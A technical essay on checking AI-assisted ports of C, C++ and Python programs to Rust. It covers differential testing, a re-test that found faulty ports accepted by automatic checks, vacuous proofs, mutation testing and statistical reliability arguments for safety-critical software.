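Errors are also easier to detect in some programs than in others. Schesch and Ernst ported SPHINCS+, which computes digital signatures in 128 configurations. All 128 worked when the comparison step was included, compared with 36 when it was left out. An error in any intermediate step usually produces a completely different signature, so even simple tests are effective. In a controller that limits its output to "valve fully open", however, a large error in the preceding calculation can leave the output unchanged.

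### Tracing a difference to its cause

One bug can make millions of inputs fail, as the byte-packing bug does, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of bugs. Hassnain read the Rust code behind the failures and grouped them by cause.

In a large program, a wrong output may appear far from the mistake that caused it. Shetty and colleagues had recorded the inputs and outputs of each C function while the original ran. When some of the million Zopfli inputs crashed the port, they used these records to find the innermost function that behaved differently from the original. The port was passing a whole list to another function where it should have passed only the part in use. The model corrected the call, and the full set of tests then passed.

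Finding the cause of a difference doesn't always show which program is right. Nine of the failures that Schesch and Ernst analysed came from the way programs read their input. Some C programs stopped at the first zero byte, and some accepted text as a number even if only its beginning was numeric, while the Rust versions read everything or reported an error. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust behaviour arguably better. Someone has to decide each case and record the decision, so that the harness can allow that difference and keep reporting others.

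Once an agent has used an input to repair the port, that input needs to be replaced, just as a held-out test does after it has been used. Differential testing makes this easy because the generator can produce new inputs for the final run. But new inputs from the same generator have the same gaps as the old ones, as happened with the Zopfli tests.

### Three ports compared with their originals

The most exact published comparison is for the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling, the project's founder, describes a two-week port from C++ to Rust of the part that reads a script and prepares it for execution. The Rust version is about 25,000 lines long. Kling decided what to port and directed the AI agents through hundreds of small prompts.

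This part of the engine turns a script into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and then into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine executes. Kling required both to be identical in the two versions. The new version had no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard JavaScript conformance suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, which tested them on every script on each page. Kling wrote in a note attached to the code that this mode stops the program at any difference in the tree or the bytecode.

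Comparing bytecode is a much stricter test than comparing what a script does. If the port had mistranslated an instruction in a branch that a web page never used, the page would have worked normally, but the bytecode would have differed. To produce identical bytecode, the Rust code had to imitate the C++ version closely, down to how it allocates registers, and Kling describes the result as not idiomatic. The component was also unusually well suited to this test because it turns text into bytecode without depending on timing or hardware.

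The comparison was possible only while both versions existed. According to Ladybird's March 2026 update, the project deleted about 20,000 lines of the old C++ code and moved parsing onto background threads. Its August update reports that CSS parsing and painting had also moved to Rust. The February results don't cover these later changes.

A team could run a ported controller alongside the old one in a similar way, sending only the old controller's commands to the machine. This would test the port on real sensor readings. But if the port would have steered differently, the vehicle would have ended up somewhere else, and the test wouldn't include the readings from there. A simulator that responds to the port's commands can test it in some of those situations.

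Krieger's TypeScript port of a Python tool had a different internal design from the original, so only their external behaviour could be compared. Anthropic reports that, after the seven scenarios described earlier, a final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original. Automatic comparison also made it practical to start again, and Krieger discarded two complete ports, revising the instructions each time, before keeping the third. Anthropic does not say how many differences the final check found, so its account shows how to organise such a comparison but not how reliable the port was.

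Gharaibeh and Baggili, in *Rusting Volatility*, do give numbers. Volatility is a Python program that investigators use to look for traces of an attack in a copy of a computer's memory. With AI models, Gharaibeh and Baggili ported 38 of its Linux plugins to 29,028 lines of Rust in 68 hours of active work. They ran both versions on 11 memory samples, removed blank lines from the outputs and compared cryptographic hashes of the rest. After they had dropped one unstable case, the 417 runs came out as follows:

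| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identical output | 255 | 61.2% |
| Different row order | 46 | 11.0% |
| Different formatting | 35 | 8.4% |
| Missing rows in the port's output | 23 | 5.5% |
| Different values | 11 | 2.6% |
| No comparison, because the original failed | 47 | 11.3% |

The outputs matched in 68.9% of the 370 runs that both programs completed. Sorting the rows and using a common format would raise that to about 91%. The other 34 runs (9%) had conflicting values or missing rows, which may mean missing evidence for an investigator. These differences arose mostly because the port skipped some entries or handled integer overflow and negative numbers differently.

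The 47 runs without a comparison deserve more suspicion than they get in the paper, which counts them in favour of the port because the Rust version never failed. When the original program fails, there is no trusted output to check the port against. Eleven of the 47 runs involved a plugin that looks for hidden kernel modules, a common way to conceal malicious software. The Python version stopped with an error because it lacked information about the newer kernel. The Rust version returned an empty result, which can be more dangerous than an error because an investigator could read it as "no hidden modules".

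### What the comparison does not cover

Shetty and colleagues' Rust version of Zopfli passed its million tests but ran up to 3.67 times slower than the C version, even with compiler optimisations. A harness can record running times, and Kling checked that Ladybird's benchmarks had not slowed down. But average times on a developer's computer don't show whether a controller will always meet its deadline, which depends on its slowest possible run on the processor it will use.

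Programs that do several things at once are even harder to compare. If two threads each take ten steps, the computer can interleave those steps in 184,756 different orders, and the order can change from run to run, so the two programs' outputs may match or differ by chance. Li and colleagues tested only single-threaded programs that always give the same output for the same input, and Eniser and colleagues excluded concurrency, network access and file operations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about software in which a sensor interrupt can arrive in the middle of a calculation.

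Hardware causes a different problem, because reading a device can change it. On many serial interfaces, reading a received byte removes it from the queue, so the old and new programs can't both read it. Testers usually replace the device with a simulation, which has only the behaviour somebody programmed into it. The original C program might read a status register twice because the first read clears an earlier error, while the new program reads it only once. If the simulated register always returns the same value, the outputs match. Recording every hardware read and write from both programs and comparing the two sequences would expose the missing read.

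Comparing the programs also misses faults they share, as in the Ariane 5 case. Some systems preserve such faults on purpose. Schesch and Ernst, for example, instruct the agent to reproduce the C program's incorrect behaviour exactly. Hassnain counted one correct Rust function as defective because it disagreed with the C original, which was wrong but served as the oracle. Such a disagreement at least draws attention to the old fault.

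## How often automatic checks accept a wrong port

Most of the success rates in the previous two sections come from teams that judged their own ports with their own checks. If a check misses errors, the rate is too high, and readers can't tell from the rate how many errors were missed. In November 2026, Hassnain tested several of these checks by again comparing ports that research teams had released with the original C programs.

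### How the re-test worked

Hassnain looked for every system that uses a language model to translate C into Rust and reports a success rate from an automatic check, and found 34. Few of the teams had tested the check itself. Only one had tested whether its check rejected ports with deliberate errors. In 25 of the systems, the model repairs the port after seeing how it behaves on certain inputs, but only six of those teams had published any results on inputs not used for the repairs.

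Hassnain re-tested the eleven systems whose teams had released runnable versions of both the original C and their Rust port, including those of Eniser and colleagues and Schesch and Ernst. Fixed scripts generated nearly all the test inputs without a language model. For command-line programs, the scripts tried each option alone and in pairs, on files including an empty one, a large one and a nonexistent one. For libraries, they called functions in fixed sequences.

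In this count, a defect is a single cause in the Rust code that makes the port crash or give a wrong output on an input for which the C program has a defined result. Hangs and failed builds don't count. An AI assistant sorted the failures by cause, and Hassnain then classified a sample of 12 without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed twice on whether a case should count, so the exact totals are somewhat uncertain.

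Inputs that trigger undefined behaviour need care because the original gives no right answer for them. Besides running the error-detecting tools described earlier, Hassnain compiled each original in several ways and dropped any input whose result changed. One variation was whether `char`, C's type for a single byte, can be negative. C leaves this to the compiler, so the byte 200 may be read as 200 or −56, and a port that matches only one of these readings isn't wrong.

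Excluding undefined behaviour also removes failures that a user would notice. One port of `uniq`, a utility that drops repeated lines, crashed, but the crash couldn't count as a defect because the original adds zero to a null pointer on every input, which the C standard leaves undefined. Hassnain kept 160 of 180 candidate defects. Of the 20 excluded, 12 involved undefined behaviour or inputs that the original's documentation rules out.

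### What the re-test found

All eleven systems had released faulty ports. The 160 defects were in 126 of nearly 1,000 ports, many of which were single functions. Of the defects, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the port differed from the original because it followed a bug fix or a recorded expected result, and a user might prefer that behavior.

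The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 faulty ports, and 56 of those 86 contained an outright error. The checks had rejected 24, and the published records contain no verdict for the other 16.

The figure of 86 out of 110 isn't a reliable estimate of how often a check accepts a wrong port, because several teams released mainly ports that had passed, so many of the ports their checks rejected are missing from the sample. Most of the 86 ports also came from two systems, with 48 from the one that Yang, Takashima and colleagues described in *VERT* (2024) and 26 from Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR.

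Someone deciding whether to use a port needs to know instead how many accepted ports are wrong. The data show this for only a few systems, and the samples are small. For example, the tests of one system, His2Trans, passed all eight libraries in the re-test, but two of them were faulty.

### Inputs that miss the error

For 81 of the 86 accepted ports, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. One of the faulty His2Trans libraries handles text buffers. Its function `buffer_append_n` should add a given number of characters to a buffer, so that a call with "hello" and 1 adds "h". The port adds the whole word. In simplified form:

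```rust
fn buffer_append_n(buf: &mut Buffer, data: &[u8], _len: usize) {
    let len = data.len();
    buf.append(&data[..len]);
}
```

The function ignores the length it receives and uses the length of the data instead. His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own on this library, but none of them calls the function. The port fails the library's existing test for it. The Rust compiler would normally warn about an unused argument, but the underscore at the start of `_len` turns the warning off. A text search for such names would have found the error, as with the two regressions in Bun.

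ACTOR's errors were subtler. Fourteen of its 26 accepted but faulty ports differ from the original only in how they read numbers. For example, Rust's usual function rejects a number with a space in front of it, such as " 12", which C's input functions accept. Nine others crash on missing words or on text that isn't valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding. Such differences are harmless in some programs, but a device that pads its readings with spaces would trigger the leading-space error with every message. Schesch and Ernst call the benchmark's tests an "imperfect proxy for correctness".

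Tests that were not used during translation give a better idea of what a check has missed. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports on ports of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The researchers ran new tests of this kind on the finished ports. The weakest port passed 125 of 203 (62%) and the strongest passed 134 of 146 (92%).

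Held-out inputs can also leave cases untested. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) translated short solutions to programming puzzles and judged the translations by fuzzing. According to Hassnain, one accepted port crashes on the input 1, which the fuzzer never tried.

### Outputs that the check ignores

In three of the accepted ports, the check did run an input that exposed the defect but looked at only part of the result.

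SACTOR, the system that Zhou, Lin and colleagues presented in *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (2025), accepted a wrong port of a card-game program, Holdem-Odds. The system requires only "soft equivalence", which means that the whole program passes its tests. The port contains a stub that returns "true" for every card. The test detects the problem and prints a failure message, but the check misses it because it reads only the exit code, which is 0, conventionally meaning success.

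Another wrong port was of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) ran whole-program tests after each piece of rewriting. Its port of `head` drops 4,095 bytes of the file used in its own test. That test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux file that acts like a full disk, and checks whether `head` reports the error, but it doesn't compare the text. The port reported the error correctly, so it passed.

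The remaining case was a port of the compression program bzip2 by a system called RustMap. The port put 5,000 stray zero bytes at the start of every compressed file, which makes the ordinary bzip2 program reject the file. The check did not detect this because it passed the file through a recovery tool before decompressing it.

Checks rejected the faulty ports when they compared the full output on an input that exposed the fault. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded inputs and found defects only in ports that ACTOR had already rejected. Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer had also rejected all six faulty files in their release. Evidence from two systems is limited, but it suggests that comparing a port with its original works well and that choosing the inputs is harder.

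### A proof that compares nothing

Yang and colleagues checked their ports with a fuzzer and, where they could, with Kani, a tool that tries to prove a statement about a program for every input within set limits. One function that passed both checks should compute hexagonal numbers, which the C original does with a formula:

```c
int hexagonal(int n) { return n * (2 * n - 1); }
```

The port uses a loop:

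```rust
fn hexagonal(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n { result += i * 2 - 1; }
    result
}
```

For n = 3, the original returns 3 × 5 = 15 and the port returns 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The port's loop adds the first n odd numbers, which sum to n².

Kani accepted the port because it never reached the line that compares the two results. The released harness ran the port on the fixed number 12 before choosing an input for the original. In this mode, Kani follows a loop for only a limited number of rounds and ignores any run that needs more. The call with 12 probably exceeded that limit, which would have left Kani with no runs to check. A comparison that no run reaches can't fail, so Kani reported what is called a vacuous success. None of the 90 bounded proofs in VERT's records reached its comparison, and 21 of them were for ports that Hassnain found to be faulty.

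The harness had another weakness, because it allowed only 0 and 1 as inputs to the original. The correct and incorrect results differ by

```text
n(2n − 1) − n² = n(n − 1)
```

which is zero for exactly those two values. Someone could have repaired the harness so that it reached its comparison with the same n for both programs, and it would still have accepted the port.

VERT's fuzzer had little effect either, at least in the released version. Its command only replays saved inputs, and just two of the 506 benchmark programs came with any. The paper by Yang and colleagues describes up to 120 seconds of random testing per program. The records don't show which method produced the passes, so it's unclear how thorough the testing was behind the reported 54% success rate for fuzzing.

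Developers can easily test for a vacuous proof by adding a statement that is always false next to the comparison and running the tool again. If the tool still reports success, it never reaches the comparison. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies a similar test to mathematical theorems that AI agents have rewritten for a proof checker. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. The idea came from a theorem whose formal version had passed a check against the original text, although two of its assumptions could not both be true.

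### Planting bugs to measure a check

Mutation testing measures how good a check is. A script makes one small change to a program that works, runs the check, and records whether the check notices. It then restores the program and makes another change. Suppose this function limits the opening of a valve to 100%:

```rust
fn limit(x: i32) -> i32 {
    if x > 100 { 100 } else { x }
}
```

If the check consists of two tests, with inputs 50 and 200, three planted changes give these results:

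| Changed condition | Output for 50 (should be 50) | Output for 200 (should be 100) | Caught? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| `x < 100` | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| `x > 101` | 50 | 100 | No |
| `x >= 100` | 50 | 100 | No |

The change to `x > 101` affects only the input 101, so the tests must include that value to catch it. No test can catch `x >= 100`, because the function still returns 100 when x is 100. The check has caught one change in three, or one in two if the harmless change is excluded. Harmless changes are often hard to tell from missed bugs in a large program, so a raw catch rate can make a check look worse than it is.

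Hassnain used this method on the re-test's own harnesses. The planted bugs were mostly swapped operators and numbers changed by one, in ports that had agreed with their originals. The results for eight of the systems were:

| System's developers or name | Ports tested | Faulty ports found | Accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs caught in the re-test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (single values), 60% (arrays) |
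| Eniser and colleagues | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Schesch and Ernst | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| Nitin and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No record | 91% |

Hassnain's tests caught only 20% of planted bugs, even though they ran 8,574 cases on the four utilities from Nitin and colleagues, far more than the original check had. About two-thirds of the missed bugs that might have mattered were in code that none of the cases ran. If a utility contained three bugs and the tests had a one-in-five chance of catching each, they would miss all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). So the fourth utility, where the re-test found nothing, may well be faulty too.

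It's safer to treat the 160 defects as a minimum than to scale them up. Hassnain found nine defects in these utilities, and if they were a fifth of the total, there would be 45. That figure is only a rough guess, because real translation errors aren't single swapped symbols and some of the planted changes were harmless.

Only one of the 34 teams had tested its check this way, and it got a much better result. *Heimdall* (2026) describes that team's system for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The developers changed one part of an instruction at a time and kept only the changes that a separate interpreter confirmed had altered the program's behaviour. Their check, which analyses the programs mathematically instead of running them, caught all 119 remaining bugs.

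A check that catches every planted bug may still miss other kinds. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) reports a test of a check for translated hardware designs. Its author generated the bugs with a script, because hand-picked ones could share his or her blind spots. The check accepted none of the 17 changes that a simulation had shown to be wrong. However, the script altered only the size and sign of numbers. The author planted no wrong operators or constants, and expects the check to accept at least one of the kinds of error left out.

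### Older and newer translation models

Many of the re-tested ports came from models that are now out of date. Yang and colleagues used Claude 2 and two small open models, Eniser and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. The number of faulty ports is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would produce. But the weaknesses in the checks don't depend on the model, since a check that reads only an exit code will miss the same wrong output whoever wrote the port.

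A better model still makes an accepted port more trustworthy. Suppose that a share p of ports is wrong before the check, and that the check accepts every correct port and a share m of the wrong ones. The share of accepted ports that are wrong is then:

```text
pm / (pm + 1 − p)
```

If 20% of ports are wrong and the check misses half of those, about 11% of accepted ports are wrong. If a better model reduces the share of wrong ports to 2% and the check still misses half, the figure falls to about 1%. But the check may miss a larger share, because when a model repairs a port until the check accepts it, the errors that remain are ones the check can't detect.

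Newer models still produce wrong ports that pass automatic checks. Schesch and Ernst used coding agents from 2026, and the re-test found defects in 36 of 149 ports. In an experiment in *Heimdall*, four agents, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each translated 51 programs without the system's checks. Each agent worked until it judged its port equivalent. The kernel's built-in safety check accepted 171 of the 204 ports, but only 35 of the 204 passed the equivalence check. Some of the other 169 stored data in a different place instead of computing a wrong value, so fewer than 169 had serious errors. Stronger models have appeared since, but nobody has yet published a comparable re-test of their ports.

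### Recommendations for testing a check

None of the eleven teams appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. Hassnain has released the test files and results, so they can dispute individual cases. The study makes four recommendations:

- **Compare every output on held-out inputs.**
- **Confirm that a proof tool reaches its comparison.** This takes one extra run with a statement that is always false.
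- **Release exactly what the check accepted.** The byte-packing function was one of 20 files, out of 286, that Eniser and colleagues released as successes although their own fuzzer had rejected them. In the port of `tail` by Nitin and colleagues, the command `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines instead of the last three bytes. Their log records a pass, but the released version failed when Hassnain ran the same tests again.
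- **Report how the check itself was tested.** For a safety-critical port, this should include the catch rate, the kinds of bug planted and the parts of the program that no input reached, because a reviewer can then read those parts first.

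## What failure-free running shows about rare failures

Suppose a port has run a million times on inputs from real use without failing. This puts an upper limit on how often it can fail, but doesn't show that it never fails.

### The three-over-n bound

If a program fails with probability p on each run, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

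```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean runs the limit is 2.95%, and after a million it is about 3 in a million. Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit because, if the true failure probability were higher, that many runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. At ten a second, a million runs take about 28 hours, so a limit of three failures in a million runs still allows one about every nine hours. The strictest requirements for critical software allow around one failure in a billion hours. To support that figure, a team needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one machine.

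### What the bound assumes

Each kind of input must appear in testing as often as it will in service. Fuzzers deliberately break this assumption, because strange inputs expose more bugs. The Zopfli port passed a million tests, but none of them used an empty file, so they gave no information about how the port handles one.

The program must also stay the same. Each time an agent repairs a port after a failed test, it produces a new program, and strictly speaking the count of clean runs goes back to zero. This matters in practice because repairs can introduce new faults. Bun's version 1.4.1, for example, fixed 15 regressions and introduced two others.

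Independence is harder to judge because a controller in level flight receives nearly the same readings again and again, so a million cycles may amount to only a few different tests. Some failures also appear only in one long run. An unsigned 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, so a million separate one-hour tests would never reach the overflow. When it happens, the counter returns to zero in C, but a Rust port compiled with overflow checks stops.

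Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence between runs can change the conclusions a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case. If successes may come in streaks and there is little other evidence that the program is reliable, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate, because a streak could explain the record.

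Finally, failure-free running is evidence of a low failure rate only if every failure would be noticed. A harness that compares a port with its original misses any error the two share, so clean runs limit only how often the two could disagree.

### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and cost rarely allows testing more than ten.

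They also examined whether the falling failure rate during debugging could predict the final failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise wrote that the requirements for the most critical software were near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

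This argument applies only partly to some ports. Butler and Finelli expected a test to take at least as long as real operation, partly because someone has to determine whether each answer is correct. For a port, the original code supplies the answer, and many processors can compare the two versions' outputs at once. A small function that keeps no memory of earlier inputs and runs ten times a second would be called about 108 trillion times in three billion hours of use. If one processor core can compare ten million calls a second, 1,000 cores can compare that many in three hours.

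Testers would then have to work out which inputs those 3 billion hours would contain. Nobody has recorded them, and an input generator will leave out any rare combination of sensor faults that its author didn't think of. Most controllers also store information about earlier inputs, which makes it much harder to cover the situations they can get into.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Testing is rarely the only evidence. The developers may have proved parts of the program correct, or may have a good record with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with test results. An assessor first uses the other evidence to judge how probable each failure rate is, then updates those probabilities as the program runs without failing.

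Few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and a convenient guess may be too optimistic. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give an example in which the developers aimed for a failure probability of 1 in 10 billion per run. The assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it, and wants to be 95% confident of a weaker claim, that the probability is at most 1 in 100 million. In the worst case, the other 10% of belief sits just above that limit, where failures are hardest to detect. The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1:

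```text
9 × e^(n × 0.99 / 100,000,000) = 19
n ≈ 75.5 million clean runs
```

The 3/n bound alone would require 300 million runs, but that reduction depends entirely on the initial confidence of 90%. Starting from 50%, the same calculation gives 297 million. In Hassnain's re-test, 36 of 149 ports from one AI system had defects, so 90% would be hard to defend for an unread port from that system.

### Whether the original's service record carries over

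The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues, so a port would get no credit for the original's record, even if the original had run for decades without a serious failure. They have some sympathy with the objection that this is too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability, but a port is not a small change because it replaces every line.

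Comparing the two programs shows how much of the record survives. If the port is wrong where the original is right, their outputs must differ. Provided that the comparison includes every output that matters, this means:

```text
port's failure rate ≤ original's failure rate + rate of differences
```

Suppose the original program fails once in 10 million hours, and it and the port have run side by side for 100,000 hours without a difference. By the 3/n bound, differences could still occur as often as 3 times in 100,000 hours, which is 300 times the original's failure rate. Lowering that limit to the original's failure rate would take 30 million hours of comparison without a difference. A proof that the programs are equivalent would rule out differences without any comparison runs, but only for the behaviour that the proof covers.

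*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor can conclude from believing that the new system is no worse than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act, such as when a reactor overheats. The assessor is also 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

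Before any tests, these beliefs guarantee very little. The worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. Clean runs quickly rule that out, as the middle column shows:

| Clean runs of the new system | Worst-case failure probability | The same, if the old system has a 50% chance of being fault-free |
|---:|---:|---:|
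| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

The middle column never falls below 0.001, however many tests succeed. The assessor has said only that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 and that the new one is no worse, so in the worst case both fail at exactly that rate. The last column keeps improving because, if the old system has no faults, a new one that is no worse has none either. A team that wants to benefit from an old system's record therefore needs evidence that the system may have no faults, which is more plausible for a small reactor-shutdown routine than for a million lines of code.

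The 90% also needs support. An original that has been repaired for years is hard to match, and the port of Bun introduced at least 19 regressions. A Rust port removes many memory errors, so it could still be the safer program if those errors caused most of the original's failures, but someone has to show that for the particular program.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to skip these calculations and use the old system's record as the starting belief about the new one, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 failure-free runs is 26 in a million, but the shortcut gives about 9 in a million. This happens because an improvement can turn a program that would soon have failed its tests into one that fails just rarely enough to pass them.

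A longer record for the old system can even reduce confidence in its replacement. Salako and colleagues found that, for a target of 1 in 100 million and 95% confidence that the new system is no worse, the old system's record helped most at around 500 million clean runs. Beyond that, more clean runs are stronger evidence that the old system is extremely reliable, but the assessor's stated beliefs still allow the new one to be much worse.

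Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study an easier case in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, where a self-driving car's software stays the same while the season changes. They calculate that, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for future work. A new environment alone can invalidate a record. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5, where people wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

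### Running the port in shadow

In shadow running, the port works on the same live inputs as the original, as in Ladybird's lockstep browsing, but only the original's commands reach the machine. The inputs occur at their real frequencies, and a mistake by the port harms nobody. If 1,000 vehicles each drove ten hours a day for a year, they would log 3.65 million hours. If no differences appeared in that time, the upper limit on their rate would be about one in 1.2 million hours. That is valuable evidence, but the limit is about 800 times higher than one in a billion hours.

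The team pays for extra computing power and must ensure that the port cannot delay the original. People must also investigate the differences, some of which will be false alarms because many controllers keep a running total of past errors and correct for it. While the port runs in shadow, its corrections have no effect, so a harmless rounding difference can grow until the outputs no longer match. Copying the original's total into the port at regular intervals prevents this, but it also hides real errors in the port that build up slowly.

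When the two programs disagree, the record shows only what happened after the original's choice. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a similar problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the simulation. They also found that when logs record a failure without its type, such as a false alarm or a missed danger, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims. A shadow log therefore needs to include the inputs and both programs' outputs, not just a count of differences.

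### Releasing the port in stages

When the port eventually takes control, it can do so in stages, on a few machines first and then on more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose expanding this way while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The tests can't support a claim about the whole lifetime, but they may support one about a small fleet's first six months, which involve far fewer flights. If those flights go well, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

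This argument also depends on prior evidence. After n clean flights, the 3/n bound alone allows a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the software has no dangerous fault, that chance is at most 2.6%, whatever n is. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next n flights.

Staged release is slow, and the team has to maintain two programs in the meantime. The first users bear a risk that later users avoid. A small fleet in a mild climate won't reveal a fault that occurs only in ice, and if every machine mishandles the same calendar date, they will all fail on that date, however gradual the release was. Each repair changes the program, so a team that patches the port between stages can't simply add up the failure-free hours from different stages.

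### Keeping a simple fallback

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, lets engineers use a complex program without trusting it completely. Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, describes a system that switches between two controllers. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether its commands keep the machine within safe limits. If they don't, a simpler, more reliable controller takes over.

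For example, a fast but untrusted routine sorts a list, and a short checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or the routine takes too long, a simple, verified but slower routine sorts the original list instead. The final result is correct whatever the fast routine does, provided that it can't interfere with the checker, the fallback routine or their data.

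The original of a port already exists and has a service record, and using it as the fallback protects against translation errors. But it is often as complex as the port, and the two share every fault that the translation preserved, so nobody can multiply their failure rates as if they failed independently. Ariane 5's main and backup units failed together because of a shared fault. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says that a simple and reliable core matters more than how different the versions are.

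With a suitable fallback, people can focus on reading the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, which may be a small fraction of the port's length. Someone must still develop and verify these parts, and the machine will perform worse whenever the fallback is in control.

The monitor also has to act early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If switching takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts braking, so a monitor that waits until an obstacle is 40 metres away reacts too late. Reacting much earlier would cause needless braking, which can be dangerous in traffic.

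Some programs have no simple safety check. If a drug pump's software calculates a dose that is within the normal range but wrong for the patient, a monitor that checks only the range will not detect the error.

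## Proving that the new program behaves like the old one

Testing compares the old and new programs only on the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input. Even a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, far more than any computer could try.

The hexagonal-number port that VERT wrongly accepted can show how a proof manages this. Suppose someone corrects its loop to add `4 * i - 3` each time instead of `i * 2 - 1`. After k rounds, the total should equal the original's formula, k(2k − 1). If it does, the next round adds 4(k + 1) − 3, which is 4k + 1:

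```text
k(2k − 1) + 4k + 1 = (k + 1)(2(k + 1) − 1)
```

The right-hand side is the original's formula for k + 1, so if the total is correct after one round, it is also correct after the next. The total is correct at the start, when it and k are both zero, so by induction the port is correct after any number of rounds.

Writing the proof also exposes a difference that ordinary tests could miss. For n = −1, the original returns 3, but the port's loop never runs and the port returns 0. The proof holds only if n is zero or more, so someone has to add that assumption and confirm that the rest of the program never passes a negative n. If n is above 32,768, the original's result no longer fits in a 32-bit integer. C leaves that case undefined, so the port may return anything.

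### Checking each translation instead of the translator

Leroy proved a whole compiler correct, so its individual translations don't need to be checked. Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, which doesn't translate by fixed rules. The alternative is translation validation, proving each translation correct after it is made. Kim and colleagues trace the idea to Amir Pnueli and two co-authors, who proposed it in 1998. George Necula applied it to an optimising compiler in 2000. More recently, a tool called Alive2 has checked the optimisations in LLVM, which both the C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler are built on.

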